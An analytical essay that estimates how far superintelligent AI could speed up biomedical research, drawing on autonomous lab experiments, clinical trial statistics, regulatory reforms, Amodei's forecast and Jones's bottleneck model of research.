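| Adam (2009) | 26,495 growth curves, from experiments lasting up to five days | Support for 12 new hypotheses about which yeast genes make certain enzymes | Helped build its model of yeast, designed the basic experiment, supplied materials, checked some results by hand |
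| Eve (2015) | 4,800 compounds, then three rounds of 96 chosen ones | In simulations, testing a third to a half of the library gave the best value | Defined the problem, built the tests, ran some of the programs, supplied materials |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo (2026) | Six rounds in six months, with 29,527 mixtures | Protein 40% cheaper than the best earlier figure | Wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded chemicals, improved the DNA and cell extract, tested the best mixtures in tubes by hand |

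Adam tested 20 hypotheses. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) report that they later found strong evidence for six of them in published papers. Adam had missed this evidence because its database was incomplete. A machine that had read everything could have skipped the experiments on those six. King and colleagues call the new knowledge modest but not trivial, and they advise keeping a technician nearby. According to the University of Cambridge, its scientists designed the format of the experiments and helped to build the model of yeast that Adam reasoned from.

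Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, estimated that Eve's intelligent screening saved only a factor of two or three. They replayed stored results from a library of 14,400 compounds, and expected a larger saving with a larger library. Eve used a simple form of linear regression to predict which compounds would work, so a superintelligence might well do much better. But Eve's best-known finding, that an experimental cancer drug called TNP-470 blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite, came from testing every drug in a collection in the ordinary way. Eve can test more than 10,000 compounds a day, so skipping some of them saves money but not much time.

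The experiments with GPT-5 are the closest thing yet to Amodei's virtual biologist, although the task was narrow. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the best mixture made a gram of protein for $422, compared with the $698 they calculated from another team's published figures. The mixture also produced 27% more protein per litre.

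It is hard to tell how much of this came from GPT-5. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the other team's paper, and also began using better DNA and cell extract. Smith and colleagues don't report a parallel search by an ordinary optimisation program, so we can't tell how many experiments GPT-5's choices saved. Nearly 30,000 mixtures is a large number. But before GPT-5 saw the other team's paper, it had suggested several of the ingredients crucial to that team's success. Only two of its 480 plates of experiments had serious design errors.

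Early on, GPT-5 noted that results for the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some of the chemicals and replaced others, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. The improvements may not carry over well to other proteins. When the researchers tried one of their best mixtures on twelve others, only six were made in amounts that a standard laboratory test could show clearly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one system and that the work needed human oversight. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

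The timing is more encouraging for the claim about directing experiments. The mixtures usually needed 20 hours to make their protein, so the chemistry for six rounds took only about five days. The project took six months, so most of the delay must have come from things like preparing materials, improving the process and sharing the robots with other users. A superintelligence with a better laboratory could reduce all of those. But this task didn't require growing cells or using animals, so it is close to a best case.

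Some companies claim much bigger gains. Brodsky reports in *The scientific sprint* that Lila Sciences says its automated laboratories found new catalysts for making hydrogen in four months, when experts had expected the search to take a decade. That is the company's own account, and unlike drugs, these catalysts don't have to work inside a living body.

### Which laboratory steps could go faster?

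Experiments on living things usually involve more waiting. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei published by Asimov Press, that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Most experiments in molecular biology require this step. Much of that time is spent growing the DNA inside *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes at best. McCarty suggests breeding faster *E. coli*, copying the DNA without cells, or switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. Any of these could save a day or two.

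Turning one cell into a million takes 20 rounds of division. *E. coli* can do this in less than seven hours and *Vibrio* in just over three, but human cells, which divide roughly once a day, need about 20 days. Researchers can start with more cells, but they can't simply replace human cells with bacteria to learn how a drug affects people. Studies of Alzheimer's disease or ageing are slower still, because both develop over decades.

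Cost limits how many experiments can run at once. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but McCarty reports that it has not fallen since 2020. At 10 cents a letter, the gene for a protein of 1,000 amino acids costs $300, so the DNA alone for 10,000 designs would cost $3 million. Cheaper DNA would help a superintelligence at least as much as it helps people, since the superintelligence would have more designs to try.

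McCarty doubts that automation will advance quickly, because biologists spend so much time working out why experiments fail. He quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling one of its projects. A superintelligence might have found the fault much faster by replacing half of the equipment at once, checking whether the problem went away, and then narrowing it down as in the search for one compound in a thousand. It would still have needed a person or a robot to swap the parts.

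## Can testing in patients be made faster?

About 92% of the drugs that companies start testing in people never reach the market. The table shows averages for drugs on their way to US approval. The times and success rates come from a review of 2011 to 2020 by the trade group BIO. The costs, in 2013 dollars, come from Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University.

| Stage | Average time | Average cost per drug tested | Share that go on |
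|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $25 million | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | $59 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | $255 million | 58% |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 1.3 years | small by comparison | 91% |

The figures in the last column multiply to 7.9%. The FDA's rough pass rates for the three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* repeats, are 70%, 33% and 25 to 30%. They make phase 3 look much harder, but the chance of passing all three is similar, at 6 or 7%.

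Estimates of the total cost per approved drug vary more. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing molecules, gives an older figure of $2.6 billion and a newer one of $879 million. Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues, who made the lower estimate, started from $173 million for a single successful drug. Adding the cost of drugs that fail raises that to $516 million, and adding what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited raises it to $879 million. Failure and waiting therefore account for about four-fifths of the cost, so a superintelligence that chose better drugs could save a lot of money even if no trial became cheaper.

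Trials have been getting longer. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) reports that the average rose from about 83 months for 2008–2013 to about 90 months for 2014–2018. Over a longer period, the FDA cut its review from 26.6 months to 9.9. (The average in the table is longer, probably because some applications need more than one round.)

Drugs fail in trials most often because they don't work well enough. Richard Harrison looked at 174 failures in phase 2 and 3 trials between 2013 and 2015 for which companies had given a reason. In 52%, the drug had too little effect, and in 24% it was not safe enough. Most of the rest were stopped for business reasons.

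### Why doctors don't trust a good explanation

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. Many doctors already prescribed them for this, and some thought it unethical to give patients a placebo instead.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs would prevent deaths. Its researchers admitted only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed in a preliminary test. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped giving patients these two drugs in 1989.

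The usual explanation is that both drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart beat. In a heart with scars or a poor blood supply, a slow signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. A superintelligence could have thought of this in advance, since doctors knew that such drugs sometimes cause the rhythm problems they are meant to treat. But it would also have needed to know whether that harm outweighed the benefit in these patients, and nobody had the data before CAST. Nearly every drug that enters phase 2 has a plausible mechanism behind it, yet 71% fail there.

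### Better tests or more compounds?

When a drug fails for lack of effect, the tests in cells and animals have wrongly indicated that it would work. A test's predictive validity is how well its results predict what will happen in patients. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that a small improvement in predictive validity is worth more than an enormous increase in the number of compounds a company screens.

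In a simplified version of their argument, predictive validity is the correlation between a compound's laboratory score and its true value to patients. Suppose both follow a bell curve and the company picks the compound with the highest score. On average, that compound's true value is the correlation multiplied by the highest score expected among the compounds tested. The last column below gives this value in standard deviations above the average compound.

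| Correlation | Compounds screened | Expected value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.62 |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than screening ten times as many compounds. With the poorer test, the company would have to screen about 23,000 compounds to get the same benefit. In Scannell and Bosley's fuller model, a gain of 0.1 sometimes helps more than screening a hundred times as many.

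This may help explain why drug development has become less productive while its tools have improved. OpenAI cites an 800-fold improvement in one method of making compounds and a billion-fold improvement in DNA sequencing. Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies' best tests are for diseases that can already be treated well. Animal tests for stomach ulcers and high blood pressure predicted results in patients well, so those conditions now have good, cheap drugs. Researchers have moved on to diseases like Alzheimer's, where the tests are much worse.

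A superintelligence could probably improve predictive validity partly by reading. In 2024, Eric Minikel, Matthew Nelson and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Anyone can look up much of that evidence before a trial begins. But even 2.6 times the average success rate is only about 20%.

Finding out whether a new test was better would also be slow. Researchers would need about 500 drugs with results in patients to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with reasonable confidence, and most diseases have far fewer.

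### Are trials slow because most drugs barely work?

Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows trials, but he blames much of the delay on having to evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. He expects much better drugs to get through trials much faster.

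The arithmetic of trial size supports him. Suppose doctors give n patients a drug and n others a placebo. Results vary between patients with a standard deviation of σ, and the drug improves the average by Δ. The difference between the two groups' averages then has a random error of about σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of passing the usual statistical test, Δ has to be about 2.8 times that error, which gives

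n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

If blood pressure varies by 10 points between patients, a trial needs about 390 patients in each group to detect the effect of a drug that lowers it by 2 points, but only 16 in each group if the drug lowers it by 10 points.

But a smaller trial mainly saves recruitment time. For example, a trial might take six months to set up, recruit 40 patients a month, and follow each patient for a year, with another year for analysis and review.

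| Drug | Patients | Recruitment | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak effect (0.2σ) | 780 | 20 months | 30 months | 50 months |
| Strong effect (1σ) | 32 | 1 month | 30 months | 31 months |
| Strong effect, but the regulator wants 3,000 patients to check safety | 3,000 | 75 months | 30 months | 105 months |

Testing the strong drug takes 96% fewer patients but only 38% less time. In the last row, using ten times as many hospitals would cut recruitment to about eight months, and adding hospitals depends on money and organisation.

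The leukaemia drug imatinib supports Amodei's argument. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who took an adequate dose. The FDA approved it in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is a harder case for him. Its developer, Takeda (2026), reports that in one phase 3 trial, 71.4% of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 10.7% on placebo. About a dozen patients in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but Takeda applied for approval with results from nearly 3,000 patients. The phase 3 trials began in late 2023, and the FDA's decision is due in early 2027.

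Trials include the extra patients partly because people may take a psoriasis pill for decades, so doctors need to know whether it keeps working and what harm it does. They also want to know whether it is better than existing pills. Serious medical problems occurred in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib and fewer than 1% on placebo, a difference that a trial of two dozen people would almost certainly have missed.

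In a 2026 interview, Amodei guessed that better drug design might bring trials down to about a year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, where experiments on rats predict drugs' effects so well that 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed. But those trials still need 10,000 to 16,000 patients, take three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough people to break a bone. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

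A high success rate doesn't shorten a trial, as Teslo says, but Amodei's argument is about how well the drugs work. Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year. A one-year trial of a drug that prevents 30% of these fractures needs about 14,600 patients. If the drug prevented 90%, about 1,050 would be enough. A reader of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, similarly argued that nobody needs a 15-year study to see that a drug works if every patient on it is perfectly healthy within months.

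### Rare harms and slow outcomes

Researchers need many patients to rule out rare harms, however well a drug works. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, the chance that none of 3,000 patients will have it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a trial has to treat about 3,000 people without any cases before doctors can be 95% confident that the side effect is rarer than one in 1,000. To show that it is rarer than one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 people. They need even more if the side effect is something like a heart attack, which some patients would have had anyway.

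Whether an unknown one-in-1,000 risk is acceptable depends on the disease. Someone with a fatal leukaemia would accept it, but a healthy person taking a pill to prevent a disease might not. A superintelligence might predict most side effects from a drug's chemistry, but it would need a record of correct predictions to show that it was reliable, and people would have to take the drugs to produce that record.

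Some harms also take years to appear, so testing more patients would not reveal them quickly. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the hormone drug diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers discovered that it had caused a rare cancer in some of these women's daughters, usually in their teens or early twenties.

Benefits can also be slow to appear. If 1% of a population develops Alzheimer's each year, a trial of a drug that immediately prevented every new case would need about 800 people in each group for a year, or 3,200 in each for three months. Adding patients can shorten this trial only because the drug acts immediately. If the drug instead slowed damage that builds up over 15 years, the treated and untreated groups might look the same for most of that time, and this problem is most extreme for drugs meant to slow ageing.

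The usual way around this is a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that companies invested 112% more in blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts surrogates, than in solid tumours, where it accepts them about half the time. Bone density is an obvious candidate for osteoporosis, but getting it qualified for use in trials took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, a lack of funding and a slow official process more than scientific difficulty. A superintelligence with access to all the old trial data could probably have done the analysis in days.

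But surrogates can mislead, as irregular heartbeats did in CAST. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride increased the density of women's spines by 35% over four years. It did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women who took it had three times as many other fractures. Fluoride makes bone denser but more brittle. Bone density may still be a good surrogate for drugs that work like existing ones, but a superintelligence would often want to test new kinds of drug.

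### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of fast testing. Moderna's received emergency authorisation in the United States 342 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

| Step | Dates (2020) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna and government scientists choose the design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Moderna makes and checks the first doses, and the FDA allows a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
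| Researchers run small trials and prepare the large one | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Researchers recruit 30,000 people and wait for infections | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| The FDA reviews the results | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Recruitment took 87 of the 126 days in the fourth row, although infections were already accumulating during that time. It helped that the vaccine worked very well, with 185 COVID-19 cases among people on placebo and 11 among those vaccinated. The pandemic also helped, because a trial of a vaccine against a rare disease could take years to record that many cases. The US government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew the results, and officials reviewed data as they came in.

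A faster thinker could have saved at most two days on the design, which took so little time because researchers had already spent years studying mRNA and the spike proteins of related viruses. A superintelligence might have done that earlier work faster, but much of it was experimental.

Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. The two Moderna doses were four weeks apart, and the main analysis counted infections from two weeks after the second. Even if all 30,000 people had received their first dose on the same day, with no small safety trial beforehand, a two-month schedule would have left only about two weeks to count infections. Deliberately infecting volunteers could have made testing faster. So could relying on antibody levels, but at the time nobody knew what level was protective.

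Even the large trials missed some rare harms. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 people, and doctors noticed only after millions had received it.

The RECOVERY trial suggests that good organisation can speed up testing as much as a powerful drug can. It produced a result for dexamethasone within three months of the first patient joining. Across all patients in that comparison, the steroid reduced deaths only from 25.7% to 22.9%, the kind of fairly modest effect that Amodei says makes trials slow. RECOVERY was fast because British hospitals recruited thousands of patients with very little paperwork, and the researchers had to follow each one for only 28 days.

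### Where AI-designed drugs stand

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked in November 2026. Zasocitinib is the closest, but people disagree about whether it counts. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. (Baricitinib does have approval for COVID-19, but BenevolentAI only found a new use for it.)

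Rentosertib fits the label better, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs gradually scar for unknown reasons. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that Insilico went from target to a candidate ready for safety studies in 18 months, compared with the usual three to four years.

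In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The gain is encouraging because the disease normally only gets worse. But the once-a-day group had 18 patients and the placebo group 17. Going by the published margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. The trial's main purpose was to check safety.

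Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and should run until the end of 2029. If half of the patients get the placebo, the formula above implies that the trial can reliably detect an effect of about 0.31σ, roughly half of what the small trial suggested. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3, if all goes well. AI seems to have saved about two years at the beginning, but testing in people, which began around the start of 2022, will take about eight years.

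The most widely quoted success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68 to 97% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12 to 74% |

Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule and phase 2 mainly tests the target, so *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at designing molecules but not yet at choosing targets. Another possibility is that AI companies have mostly worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes this explanation to Bender and colleagues.

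Investors are more optimistic. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook compared the same 40% with an industry average of 29% and predicted that overall success could rise from about 8% to 18%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more recent phase 2 figure of 45% but warns that the data are limited. Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI has improved the odds. Ren Feng, Insilico's chief scientific officer, told City News Service that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate because too few have finished late-stage trials.

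Some AI-discovered drugs have also failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, mentions an ALS drug from Verge Genomics that never got past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's setbacks, adds Recursion's REC-994, which had limited effects, and BenevolentAI's own lead drug. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report that an August 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". These results come from today's AI, and most of the drugs began with systems much weaker than those of 2026. We can infer little from them about how well a superintelligence would choose targets, but they show how long it would take to find out whether its choices were right.

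### Changing the rules

Several recent changes could make approval faster:

- In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that promise some companies a review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. This saves less than a year out of ten.
- In February 2026 the agency's leaders said that one large trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval, instead of two. Companies often run the two trials side by side, as Takeda did, so this should save more money than time.
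- New British rules, in force since April 2026, combine the ethical and regulatory reviews of a proposed trial.

The change most relevant to a superintelligence is the "plausible mechanism" pathway, which FDA leaders described in November 2025. Earlier that year, doctors in Philadelphia had treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that a large team designed and made for him alone in six months. No ordinary trial could test a drug made for one patient. Under the new pathway, the FDA can rely much more on the reasoning behind a treatment if doctors know the exact genetic fault and can confirm that they have corrected it. CAST's researchers had no such certainty about what was killing their patients. Many rare diseases come from a single faulty gene, so a superintelligence might get treatments to those patients fairly quickly. Most cases of cancer and Alzheimer's don't have a single genetic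 cause.

The rules for AI itself have changed less. Singh describes draft FDA guidance from January 2025 that sets out seven steps for judging whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular regulatory decision. The guidance doesn't cover AI that companies use to discover drugs. In December 2025 the agency accepted its first AI tool for use in trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) supports testing each model for a specific purpose but calls for the FDA to move much faster. It also maintains that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

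In June 2026 Amodei called for the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He expects many treatments that "work really well out of the blue" (quoted in Transformer) and wants regulators to be less sceptical of them. Teslo would rather have more small, early trials, because AI needs data from people to design better drugs. She recommends Australia's system, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. Her proposal looks more useful while a superintelligence is still learning how a disease works, and Amodei's once it has found a very good drug.

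Companies would have to recruit patients even with both reforms. Bijan Salehizadeh, a biotech investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that he fears AI will help mainly with statistics and paperwork, not with opening hundreds of hospital sites and enrolling people at each. A superintelligence could probably match patients to trials and negotiate with hospitals much better than companies do now, but patients would still have to agree to take part.

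### Making the drug

After a drug is approved, companies have to manufacture it, and how hard that is depends on the kind of drug. Pills are usually cheap to make. A 12-week course of sofosbuvir, which cures hepatitis C, cost $84,000 when the drug went on sale in the United States in 2013, but Andrew Hill and colleagues estimated that a course could be made for about $68 to $136. The price of a drug like that reflects patents and research costs much more than production costs.

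Treatments made for one patient at a time are much more expensive. In CAR-T therapy, technicians take a patient's immune cells, alter them to attack a cancer and put them back. This takes weeks, and the first such therapies cost more than $370,000 per patient. A superintelligence could make them cheaper by designing versions that don't have to be made separately for each patient, and researchers are already testing some of these. Vaccines are cheap per dose, but making billions of doses takes time. Pfizer had hoped to ship 100 million doses of its COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2020 but halved that target, partly because it could not get enough raw materials of the right quality.

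## How much would research speed up overall?

Suppose a medical project takes ten years. People spend four of those years thinking, planning and writing, and six waiting for cells to grow, mice to age and patients to get better or worse. A superintelligence that did all the thinking instantly would finish in six years, 1.67 times as fast. One that thought only ten times as fast as people would finish in 6.4 years, 1.56 times as fast. So most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, and speeding up the project by more than 1.67 times would require shortening the wait.

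Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster, which is always less than 1/(1 − p). If only one of the ten years were waiting, the limit would be ten times. If nine were, it would be 1.11.

### One project or a hundred

The 1.67-fold speedup applies to latency, the time that one project takes from start to finish. Throughput, the number of projects finished per year, can grow much more. A superintelligence that started a hundred of these projects every year would get no results for the first six years, and then a hundred results a year.

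Running many projects at once can still bring a cure sooner, because most attempts fail. Suppose each project has an 8% chance of success, about the rate for drugs that enter trials. Trying one idea after another would take 12.5 attempts on average, or 75 years at six years each. Trying a hundred ideas at once would give a 99.98% chance of at least one success after six years. But this assumes that the attempts fail independently. If all hundred drugs depend on the same wrong theory of Alzheimer's disease, they will all fail.

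Running projects side by side also does little for serially dependent ones, which still have to wait for each other.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would give us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. In McCarty's summary, this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

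A thousand years of progress in ten years and a hundred years in one are both a hundredfold speed-up, but the second is harder because of latency, the time each experiment takes. In ten years, researchers can repeat a one-year experiment ten times and change something each time, but in one year they get only one try. Amodei thinks that some things can't be deduced, and that researchers can learn them only by repeating experiments and redesigning equipment a certain minimum number of times. A century of progress in one year would require nearly everything to work the first time, including the animal experiments and the new laboratory equipment.

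His guess of a tenfold speed-up rests partly on his view that a few very able people make most of the major discoveries. He says these discoveries often came from small projects that looked unpromising, which suggests ingenuity mattered more than money. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once.

The last point is a good reason to expect higher throughput, but the others are weaker. A scientist who makes one big discovery gets more money and better students, so a second discovery may reflect those advantages as well as skill. People also tend to forget the small, unpromising projects that led nowhere.

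The forecast also depends on how long each try takes. Amodei assumes about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well, and "a few tries" for each problem. The table compares that with two figures from the discussion of trials.

| Time for one try | Source of the figure | Complete tries in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Amodei's assumption | 10 |
| 31 months | Example of a single trial of a strong drug | 3 |
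| About 8 years | Testing rentosertib in people | 1 |

Three tries might be enough, so the forecast could hold even if drug development is somewhat slower than Amodei assumes, but it would still have to be much faster than it was for rentosertib. Amodei also concedes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within the decade, we might not know it by then.

### Jones's model

Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speed-up is a guess. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) gives a formula that shows what would have to be true for such a guess to be right. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The speed-up depends on three things: the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how badly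 a slow task holds up the others. The parameter θ (theta) measures the last of these.

In his notation, the rate of progress is

Ż = ζ Z^φ [∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer, and Ż is how fast it improves. r(j) is the output of task j, and ζ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as it accumulates. The bracketed term, with its exponent, is a kind of average of all the outputs, and θ determines which kind.

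For two equally important tasks with outputs a and b, setting θ to −1 gives ((a⁻¹ + b⁻¹)/2)⁻¹, or 2/(1/a + 1/b), which is the harmonic average of a and b. The next table shows how much it differs from an ordinary average when one task's output is a thousand times the other's.

| θ | Kind of average | Average of 1 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 500.5 |
| 0 | Geometric | 31.6 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.998 |
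| −∞ | The smaller number | 1 |

Even if the 1,000 became infinite, the harmonic average would be only 2. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) said that "bottlenecks kill infinities". Amdahl's law also uses a harmonic average to calculate the overall speed of a job from the speeds of its parts.

Jones then assumes that researchers divide a fixed budget optimally between people and machines. American figures suggest about two-thirds of research spending goes to people, so he often gives machines the remaining third. If θ is −1 and machines become infinitely good at everything they do now, progress becomes (2/3)⁻², or 2.25, times as fast.

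The square arises because perfect machines speed up research in two ways. In this model, each group of tasks slows progress in proportion to what researchers spend on it, so perfecting the machines removes a third of the delay and makes research 1.5 times as fast. Researchers can then spend the third of the budget that had gone to machines on the human tasks, which makes those 1.5 times as fast too.

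Amdahl's law would give only the first factor of 1.5. The second depends on money speeding up the remaining work. Money can't make mice age faster, but it can pay for more mouse studies at the same time, so Jones's figures are a better guide to how much research gets done than to how long each study takes.

The 2.25 figure also depends on every machine becoming perfect. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the microscopes and centrifuges that do the rest don't improve, infinitely good AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.44.

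### Taking over human tasks

Much larger gains are possible if AI also does work that people do now. If people keep a fraction ρ of their present tasks and the machines are infinitely good at everything else, the speed-up for θ = −1 is (2ρ/3)⁻². The next table gives these limits and the results of Jones's general formula for weaker and stronger bottlenecks.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −0.5) | Jones's main case (θ = −1) | Stronger bottlenecks (θ = −2) |
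|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 27 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| 90% | 3,375 times | 225 times | 58 times |

In the main case, research can't speed up tenfold until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, however good the AI is. If AI does 60% of them, machines have to become about 100 times more productive to reach tenfold, but if it does 80%, about ten times is enough. Taking over many tasks isn't enough by itself either. In an example from Jones, machines start with half of all research tasks and take over the rest without getting any better, and progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast.

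The table's figures for AI in biology are generous because they assume that incubators, microscopes and scanners also become infinitely good. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the same formula gives a maximum speed-up of about 18 times, rather than 225, when AI takes over 90% of human tasks. A tenfold speed-up would then require AI to take over about 78% of human tasks.

Amodei also forecasts a speed-up of roughly ten times, so he and Jones disagree less than it might seem. The powerful AI Amodei describes, which can direct robots and technicians, could easily cover half of a biologist's tasks. Whether it covers 78% depends mostly on how far robots can take over the work with tubes, cells and animals, which Jones doesn't estimate.

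He suggests that researchers could divide drug discovery into small tasks, measure which ones AI does more cheaply than people, and put the result into the formula. They could model the list on PaperBench, a test that divides the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small tasks. The best AI system in 2025 could do 21% of that work.

### How good is the estimate of θ?

The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which compared the impact of teams' papers and patents with the usual impact of each member's work, in hundreds of fields. In the typical field, a team's impact was about the harmonic average of its members' usual impact, so the weaker members influenced the result most. For example, if one scientist's papers usually get 10 citations and another's get 90, their joint papers would get about 18, rather than the simple average of 50.

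Applying this finding to superintelligence is a big step. Jones acknowledges in a footnote that the study compared people, not machines, and argues that the same principles apply. But a weak co-author is different from a slow experiment. A scientist with a strong record may also put less effort into a joint paper with a beginner, which would make bottlenecks look stronger than they are. And the differences between scientists are tiny compared with the improvements the formula has to cover.

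Jones also points out that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷ in fifty years, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled. Economists can run in seconds a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet he sees no sign that they understand the economy ten times faster. He makes a similar point about AlphaFold and drug design.

These examples show that an enormous improvement in one task doesn't transform a whole field, but they are weak evidence about θ. Suppose computing had a 3% weight in the economy and θ were 0, so that improving one task could in principle raise output without limit. A 10¹⁷-fold improvement in computing would then multiply output by 10^(0.03 × 17), or about 3.2. The data on computers fit that just as well as they fit θ = −1.

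*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* raises sharper objections to relying on economists' estimates of this kind of parameter. The essay is about AI research, where the scarce resource is computing power for experiments. It points out that the estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, so using them to predict the effect of a millionfold change is very risky. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having workers who are smarter or think faster.

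The essay also argues that bottlenecks weaken over time. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they will get in each other's way, but within a few years the managers can reorganise the factory to make use of them. Estimates of θ over longer periods do tend to be closer to 0, where there is no fixed limit. A superintelligence could presumably reorganise research much faster than people do.

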